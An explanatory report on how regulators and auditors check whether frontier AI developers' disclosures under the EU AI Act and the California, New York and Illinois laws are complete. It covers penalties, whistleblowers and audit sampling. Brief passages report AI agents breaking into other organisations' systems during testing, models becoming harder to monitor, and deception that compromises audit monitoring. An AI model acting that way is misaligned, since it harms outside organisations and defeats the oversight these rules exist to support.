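# How regulators check whether frontier AI developers' safety and capability disclosures are complete

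## What developers must disclose and what makes a disclosure complete

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The European Union has required them to report on the dangers of their models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The reports cover what a model can do, how the company tested it, what protections it has and what later went wrong. Companies publish some of this information and send the rest only to a government office, whose staff must decide how much to rely on it.

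Regulators can ask whether a developer's report is correct, meaning that every statement in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it contains everything the developer has a duty to disclose. Suppose a developer runs eleven tests of whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model fails ten of them but succeeds in the eleventh, when it has more time and better tools. The developer then sends the regulator a report that accurately describes the ten failures and omits the eleventh test. The report is correct, but it is incomplete if the developer had a duty to report all eleven results. A regulator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model cannot break into networks.

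To check a report for errors, a checker can pick a reported result, ask for the log of that test or run it again, and compare. This won't reveal a test that the report omits, because nothing in the report refers to it. To find omissions, the checker needs a list of all the tests that took place to compare with those in the report. The developer usually has that list and the regulator does not, because the developer's staff ran the tests on the developer's machines.

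Asking the developer for the list of tests helps only in part. If one team writes both the list and the report, the eleventh test may be missing from both for the same reason, whether that is an honest filing mistake or concealment. The checker wants a list produced independently of the report. Source records, such as computing logs and incident tickets, come close because people and machines create them in the course of work, before anyone decides what to report. Papers held by people outside the reporting team also come close, such as a contractor's copy of the findings from a test it ran. But the developer holds most of the source records too, and contractors have often signed confidentiality agreements.

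### Four kinds of gap

Some omissions are easier to notice than others. If the law requires a specific item, such as a description of how the company trained the model, a reader who knows the law can see when it is missing. If the law requires only a class of items, such as all relevant test results, a reader can see that the report contains some results but not whether others were left out. For example, if a developer runs eleven tests and reports ten, a reader cannot tell from the report that the eleventh is missing.

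A disclosure can also be incomplete because it cites a report that the developer does not supply. A company may write that an outside laboratory examined the model and found no serious danger, without including the laboratory's report. The citation shows that the report exists, so a checker can ask for it. Until it arrives, the checker has only the company's account of the findings and cannot tell whether the laboratory placed conditions on them.

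A developer may also report a result without the conditions needed to interpret it. For example, a score of 30% on a set of hacking problems is reassuring if the model had good software tools and many attempts at each problem, but much less so if it had no tools and one attempt. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A specialist can notice this kind of gap from the report alone because she knows which conditions it should state.

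The last kind is a fact that the developer does not know. A model may have an ability that nobody thought to test, or a customer may have suffered a harm that the company never heard about. Comparing the disclosure with the company's own records will not reveal such a fact, because neither contains it. Whether the omission makes the disclosure incomplete depends on what the company has a duty to report. If it has to report only what it has discovered, its report can be legally complete even though the regulator does not know the most important fact.

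### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail, and companies can use it to show that they comply. Dangerous capabilities are covered in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter, according to a comparison of the four legal regimes by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Meta has not signed, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. Under the Code, companies commit to providing a Model Report, the main safety document on a model, but a regulator can expect only evidence of compliance from a company outside the Code, not a document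 of that name.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The three American laws share most of their wording. California's Senate Bill 53 came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives its text. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed it on March 27, 2026. The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations,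 and put most of the duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

A framework is a company's written procedure for finding and handling dangers. A transparency report is a fairly short document that accompanies a new model. In it, every frontier developer gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few other basics. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company may include all this in its system card, the public document that describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The EU's Model Report is much more detailed and contains the company's reasons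 for thinking the risks acceptable, its test results, its safeguards and their limitations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

| Law | What the developer owes | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (duties since August 2, 2025) | Framework | AI Office, unredacted | Within 5 business days of internal approval, which must come at least 2 weeks before the model goes on the market |
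| | Model Report | AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | By the time the model goes on the market; updates at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| | Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
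| California SB 53 (in force January 1, 2026) | Framework | Public | Standing duty; yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| | Transparency report | Public | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
| | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| | Critical safety incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
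| New York RAISE Act (in force January 1, 2027) | Framework and transparency report | Public | As in California |
| | Summaries on internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months, or on a schedule that the office accepts |
| | Critical safety incident reports | The same office | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 1, 2027) | Transparency report | Public | Before or at release |
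| | Summaries on internal use | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| | Critical safety incident reports | The Agency and the Attorney General | Within 72 hours |
| | Framework | Public | From January 1, 2028 |
| | Independent audit | Summary and redacted report to the public; redacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General | Yearly from January 1, 2028; publication within 30 days of the auditor's report |

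A developer may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert the appropriate authority, which may be the police.

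The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its framework and audit requirements from January 1, 2028. It gives no such date for the transparency report, the internal-use summaries or the incident reports, so on a plain reading these requirements begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note written before the act was signed, puts transparency reporting in 2028 as well, but the wording of the statute favours the earlier date. One difficulty with that reading is that a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. The companies concerned should already have a framework because of California's requirements.

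New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a statement of its identity, owners and contact details. The statement doesn't cover model capabilities, but it gives the state a list of companies that should be filing reports, so the state can notice missing reports from developers it might otherwise not know about.

### Who sees what

The EU and the three American states take nearly opposite approaches to who receives these documents. In the EU, the regulator receives the full framework and Model Report, while the public gets a summary only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the three states, the framework and the transparency report are public from the start, but the developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and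 why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws requires the developer to send the unredacted versions of these two documents to the state as a matter of course, so state officials start with the same redacted text as the public.

Incident reports and the summaries on internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models before or apart from any release, go only to the authorities. California receives both through a confidential channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes, and all three states exempt them from public records requests. The public gets a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An outsider who knows of an incident will therefore have trouble telling whether the developer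 reported it. The laws also let members of the public report incidents, which gives the state some information that did not come from the developer.

### What the laws count as complete

None of the three state laws defines completeness, and neither does the glossary of the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute lists "completeness" among the things that signatories safeguard in their technical documentation, but its fuller account of the same measure mentions only precision, secure storage and protection from unauthorised changes. *Article 91* of the AI Act provides for fines when a developer answers a request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material. The request must specify what information the regulator wants, so it serves as the list of what a complete answer must contain.

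For the regular reports, a checker has to work out the standard from the wording of each duty, which varies a good deal. The European Commission's chapter calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with a description of how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. The eleventh test clearly belongs in such a report. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer that has covered every item on the Code's lists may still have to disclose more. The standard is demanding but also vague, because the developer is the first to judge what is relevant. Smaller companies may go into less detail.

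The state laws require a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its own framework, and their results. Suppose a developer runs eleven tests and reports ten. If the framework called for the eleventh, the summary should cover it. If some engineers ran it on their own initiative, the developer can argue that it had no duty to disclose it. The same omission may therefore breach EU rules but be lawful in California, where the developer writes the framework that limits its duty. The state laws also do not specify how much a summary may leave out. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban probably covers a developer that presents the ten results as all of its testing, but it is less clear that it covers one that lists them without saying whether it ran other tests.

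The rules for supporting reports also vary. Signatories of the EU Code must include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, but only to the extent that existing confidentiality obligations permit and the outside party keeps control over publication. A Model Report can therefore cite a study without including it and still comply. The state laws require only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The Code also requires signatories to describe the conditions behind a result in some detail and to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help readers interpret the evaluations in the report but cannot reveal evaluations that were left out. The state laws have no comparable requirement, although Illinois calls for machine-readable summaries to make verification easier.

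The four regimes differ less in how they treat facts that the developer does not know. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can start running once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by delaying a conclusion. The EU's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must provide details to the best of its knowledge. But the Code also requires it to look for relevant information in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. If the company still lacks some of the required information, it must say so in the report, which allows the regulator to follow up.

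How the rules define an incident matters as much as when the reporting period begins. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is killed or injured. Under the EU Code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer must file a first report within five days. In the three states, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could omit this theft from its incident reports there and the reports would still be complete.

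Signatories to the Code also keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, with results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. They keep track of their key decisions about risk as well, though they need not gather these in one place before a request comes. Comparing the description of evaluations with the Model Report could reveal a test that appears in only one of them, but the developer writes both, so the comparison would not reveal a test omitted from both.

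People who want fuller disclosures disagree about how to get them. Some want the law to specify what developers must disclose and set penalties larger than what developers save by leaving things out. Others want independent auditors to compare developers' reports with their internal records. A third group thinks governments have to test the models themselves and place their own staff inside the companies, because the records auditors rely on come from the developer. Other people doubt that longer disclosures provide more assurance, and would prefer a short report that somebody can check.

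## The view that legal duties and penalties should secure completeness

People who favour legal duties and penalties argue that, because the developer holds the records and the regulator does not, the law should leave the searching to the developer and punish any omission with a penalty larger than the gain from it. The regulator would then need to prove an omission only occasionally, provided the penalty was heavy enough for other companies to notice.

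Relying on legal duties and penalties is attractive because the EU's AI Office is small. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The office has too few people to go through every large developer's test logs, but it may have enough to write questions and pursue bad answers.

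Liability also changes what a company does before it answers a regulator. A lawyer about to sign an answer about a model's hacking tests may accept whatever list the safety team gives her if omissions carry no penalty. But if the Commission can fine the company even for negligence, she has a reason to ask the engineers who run the computers whether they know of any other tests, and the company has a reason to keep a register so that they can tell her. That register would be the kind of independent list that an outside checker lacks.

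Just before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups argued in a letter to it, which Soares describes, that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used" where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published a second open letter in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about computing use and test results, so they evidently don't expect penalties alone to be enough.

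### From a question to a fine

The AI Office may begin with what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. The Commission can then use Article 91 to request the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, or any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to make such a request. The company may have its lawyers reply, but according to the Commission's published text of the Act, the company remains fully responsible if their answer is incomplete.

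EU law often distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request made by formal decision, which it must answer. Since July 2026, the AI Act has drawn this distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not for the models themselves. Under the amendment that added the distinction, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a simple request must state that the company need not reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. Only a formal decision must include a warning about incomplete answers, although a later article of the amendment allows fines for incomplete replies to either kind of request. Article 91 of the Act, which covers models, provides for only one kind of request, which the company must answer.

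| | Simple request about an AI system | Decision about an AI system | Article 91 request about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers for which the request must threaten fines | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Daily penalty until the answer arrives | No | Yes | No express power |
| Maximum fine for a bad answer | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

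The daily penalty could matter a good deal to a company that has a damaging document. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, the AI Office can charge a company that ignores a decision about an AI system up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The corresponding article on models mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting the amount, but does not grant the power to impose them. A model developer that withholds a document for a year therefore seems to risk a single fine, and the delay would be only one factor in setting it.

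The European Commission's *Article 101* caps that fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies to incomplete answers and to breaches of the Act's other rules for models. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings and hears the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

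The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs these proceedings. A company has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its response must itself be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission closes the case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete information. For example, if a developer persuaded the Commission to close a case in 2027 by claiming that its model had failed every hacking test, the Commission could reopen it if a log of a successful test turned up in 2029. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years that only court proceedings can extend. This matters more for omissions than for most breaches because omissions tend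 to come to light late.

### The first requests

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A law firm's note on Mondaq gives August 29, but that is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on August 26. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) dates the post to the weekend of August 29 and 30.

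The requests covered safety and copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

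Euractiv and the Mondaq note both say that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave that figure for the copyright and safety questions together, in a statement quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. His statement is the better evidence. The accounts can be reconciled if nearly every recipient got copyright questions and a few also got safety questions. Mätzler's description suggests this, since he says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

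He also says that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is odd because Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. According to Euractiv, companies had to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before it fined a company for not answering. Article 101 does not require that second request. Months earlier, Virkkunen had said that answering would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported. Still, a company that gave too little information might cite the title to argue that it had not been negligent. The Commission could avoid that argument by dropping the word "simple".

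Every company had replied by November 9, and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

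ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes an interview in which Virkkunen explained why. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Asking a company how many incidents it has had is useful to a regulator worried about omissions, because a company that reports three incidents has not said that there were only three. If the company answers "three" and a fourth comes to light, the Commission can treat the answer as incorrect or incomplete without first arguing over whether the fourth was serious enough to report. The Commission could also ask how many hacking tests the company has run. It can't ask specifically about a kind of test or incident it has never heard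 of, though a broad enough question would cover some of those.

Penalties also require a duty that clearly applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to the summary of Euronews reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act exempts some research activities, and the agents were in testing. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. On December 4, a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

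### Penalties in the American states

California's SB 53 sets much smaller penalties. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The total penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations. Ten missing incident reports would probably count as ten violations, but ten results missing from a single transparency report may count as only one.

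SB 53 also has no counterpart to Article 91, so officials who suspect an omission must rely on the Attorney General's ordinary power to subpoena documents in an investigation.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the best known of the summer's incidents, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, so a court could uphold it without deciding whether any disclosure was false or incomplete.

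### How much a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will omit a result if it gains more from the omission than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. If the chance that the Commission discovers an omission and imposes the maximum is 5%, the expected cost is €60 million, or about 13 hours of turnover. If the omission lets the developer release a model early enough to gain €600 million, cancelling that gain would require either a fine of €12 billion (30% of turnover) or a 50% chance of detection. In California, the same 5% chance of a single $1 million penalty gives an expected cost of $50,000.

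Nobody has measured the chance of detection, so the 5% is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out costs that may be larger than the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market if the evidence at first sight shows that the company broke the rules, even before it opens formal proceedings. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it about €2 billion. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

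Other factors lower the expected cost. The Commission rarely fines a company the maximum, and it faces pressure from the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

Tax returns give some idea of how much detection matters. Americans face broadly the same penalties whatever kind of income they hide. Yet the Internal Revenue Service estimated that from 2014 to 2016 taxpayers misreported only about 1% of the income, mostly wages, that payers reported to it and withheld tax from. The estimate was 55% for income with little or no outside reporting. Part of the difference probably comes from poor record-keeping by the self-employed, but it is unlikely that all of it does. A developer's internal tests are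 much more like the second kind of income, because outsiders report little or nothing about them.

Heavy penalties can also discourage testing. If a company can be fined for omitting a bad result but not for failing to run the test, it may choose not to test. The EU limits this incentive by requiring signatories of the Code of Practice to evaluate their models and look for incidents. California gives developers more room to avoid tests because they write their own frameworks.

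### Fines for misleading merger filings

The European Commission has long fined companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information, mostly in merger control, where companies must describe their businesses before the Commission approves a deal. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017.

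Two later cases are closer to omissions. In January 2017, when General Electric wanted to buy a maker of wind turbine blades, it told the Commission that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was offering customers a more powerful one, and fined the company €52 million in 2019. In 2021 the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company, €7.5 million for failing to disclose a research project that belonged with a business it had promised to sell.

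In the first two cases, information from outside the filing exposed the company. In one it was a public change to a privacy policy, and in the other a tip from a third party. Rival companies and customers often know about a turbine that is for sale but are much less likely to know about a test on an unreleased model, so the Commission should expect fewer tips about AI developers.

The fines were also far below the maximum that the AI Act now allows. Merger law caps fines at 1% of turnover for each infringement. Facebook paid about 0.4% of its 2016 turnover for two infringements, and General Electric paid about 0.05% of its turnover. At Facebook's rate, the developer with €40 billion in turnover would pay roughly €176 million, so a 5% chance of being fined has an expected cost of about €9 million. At General Electric's rate, the expected cost is about €1 million.

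These cases don't show that fines fail to deter, because all three companies misinformed the Commission before it fined Facebook in May 2017. They show only that the Commission will fine a company that gives it bad information. The Commission still pursues such conduct. Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents.

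### Insiders

Reports from employees are the most promising way to raise the chance of detection, because employees know about tests that no outsider has heard of. Suppose each person who knows about an omitted test has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If twenty know, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the expected cost of the maximum fine rises from €60 million in the earlier example to about €400 million. Colleagues have similar loyalties and fears, and often own company shares, so their decisions are not independent and the true figure for twenty people is probably lower. But the example suggests that a large test programme would be harder to hide than one awkward result.

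The AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. Help Net Security describes a secure inbox where they can report in any EU language, follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. The AI Office's general complaints form, by contrast, requires identification and doesn't cover model providers' duties. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain through a separate channel, which isn't anonymous either. They may notice that the documentation they received lacks detail, but they can't see the developer's internal tests.

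Anonymity protects an insider less when few people know about an undisclosed result. If only three engineers saw it, the developer can guess who reported it as soon as the Commission asks. The insider then needs legal protection against dismissal. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and national laws implement that protection. An engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract may find the protection hard to use.

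SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to stop them reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Contracts that silence employees are a concern in this industry. Vox revealed that, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could otherwise lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

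The protections have several gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers who might come across a missing test. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of state or federal law to the authorities. But if the developer's framework didn't call for the eleventh test, omitting it may breach no law, and protection for an employee who reports the omission would depend on the danger it reveals. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it does not list foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who tells the AI Office that a Model Report omits a test therefore has no clear protection under that act, even though the AI Office is the only regulator entitled to the full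 report.

Neither the AI Office nor California pays whistleblowers for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Under the same terms, a whistleblower would receive at least €120 million from a €1.2 billion fine, which might well persuade an engineer to report even if she stood to lose her career and her shares.

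## The view that independent auditors should check the records

Supporters of auditing want outside auditors to compare a company's reports with its records every year, much as accountants check financial statements, and to tell other people what they find, so that oversight doesn't depend on an engineer coming forward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of the work.

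Proponents of independent audits argue that outsiders can't judge a company's safety claims from published information, because companies keep many of the relevant details secret, often for good reasons. A company's own safety staff can see those details, but they work for a business that wants to release its models quickly. Proponents also doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology to do the inspections themselves. They would have private organisations carry out the audits, while governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish bad ones.

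In an audit, as they define it, the auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation matters more for completeness, because if the law requires the company to report every relevant result, an auditor who measures the company against the law has to ask whether any are missing.

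### Checking in both directions

Financial auditors test accounts in two directions. In vouching, an auditor starts from a sale recorded in the accounts and looks for the delivery note, to check that the sale took place. In tracing, she starts from the delivery notes and looks for each one in the accounts, to check that the accounts include every sale.

An auditor of an AI developer would check whether a reported result is correct by finding the log of that test, which is called vouching. She would check whether the report is complete by picking a test run from the computing logs and looking for it in the report, which is called tracing.

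Suppose the logs show 20,000 test runs on a new model, and the auditor checks 59 of them at random. If the developer omitted a share p of the runs from its disclosure, her chance of catching at least one omission is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁹. That is about 95% if the developer omitted 5% of the runs, but about 6% if it omitted one in 1,000. She would need to check about 2,800 runs to have a 95% chance of catching omissions that rare.

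Even if all 59 sampled runs appear in the report, the developer could still have left out many others. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the developer omitted less than about 5% of its runs, but with 20,000 runs, nearly 1,000 could still be missing.

Random sampling is good at catching widespread carelessness, such as a filing error that drops every test from one of the company's offices. But it is poor at catching a developer that hides a bad result, because the developer needs to omit only the few runs in which the model succeeded.

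For this reason auditors also search where an omission would matter most. Suppose the developer left out 20 runs, all from a group of 400 in which the finished model attempted hacking with good tools and plenty of time. A random sample of 59 runs from the whole log has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 96% for a sample of 59 from the group of 400. If only one run is missing from the group, the chance falls to 15%, and the auditor would do better to check all 400.

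The auditor can find such groups by looking for runs that took unusually long, runs without the model's safeguards and runs shortly before release. Financial auditors look at the bills a company paid after the end of the year to find debts missing from its year-end accounts. Similarly, an AI auditor could look at payments to outside evaluators to find studies missing from the report. She would still want to check some runs at random, because a developer that can guess which runs she will check can hide an unfavorable one under a harmless label.

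Many runs will be missing from the report for innocent reasons. If a tenth of all runs crashed or were only software checks, about six of the 59 will be missing. For each one, the auditor has to decide whether the developer was required to report it and whether to believe the developer's explanation.

The logs may also be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means checking whether a company's known activities account for all the computing power it used. This is much better at detecting unreported training than unreported testing. If a developer's machines ran for 10 million processor-hours in a quarter and the logged activities account for 99% of that, 100,000 processor-hours remain unexplained. That is too little to train a large model, but if a hacking test takes 100 processor-hours, it is enough for 1,000 tests.

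### What each level of audit could find

How thorough these checks can be depends on the auditor's access to the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, or degrees of confidence in the auditor's conclusions. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Omissions it could find | Omissions it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
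| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote use of several versions of the model; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff interviews | Selective reporting of favourable results | Anything outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training |
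| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; detailed logs and computing accounts | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that show any tampering, across all machines; inspections at short notice | Even fairly small hidden training runs and uses of a model | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

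A limited-assurance audit would probably miss the eleventh test. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so she wouldn't search the logs. She would run her own tests, but the model in the example succeeds only with more time and better tools, and according to the paper, a limited audit is likely to miss abilities of that kind.

With moderate assurance, the auditor sees samples of the test logs. The calculation for 59 runs assumes that every run in the log is equally likely to be selected, so it doesn't hold if the developer chooses which logs to hand over. An auditor who draws her own sample from a full index of runs can catch a developer that reports only its better results, provided the developer does this often enough.

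High assurance would let the auditor search the whole log, which should reveal the eleventh test if the developer recorded it. If the developer kept the test out of the log, she might need very high assurance, because running a test uses little computing power compared with training, and the paper describes only that level as likely to detect small hidden uses of a model.

The paper recommends limited assurance as a baseline for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even if every company met those goals, a developer could still conceal a test. In January 2026, the paper said high assurance might become feasible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

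Some proponents of independent audits call the difficulty of ruling out important omissions the "completeness problem". Besides sampling and compute accounting, they propose having auditors compare companies' public and private documents and rewarding insiders who reveal omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get enough evidence.

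The paper also warns against auditing only a company's best-known model. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a more dangerous one that only its staff use. An audit of the public model could be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, including how it divides computing power among projects.

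### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit, according to Skadden. The yearly requirement starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether the company wrote and followed its framework and published its transparency reports, but does not judge whether its models are safe.

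In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. That problem would affect an auditor who had to judge safety, but it matters less for checking completeness. An auditor would not need to predict a model's behavior to find out whether a company conducted eleven assessments and reported only ten.

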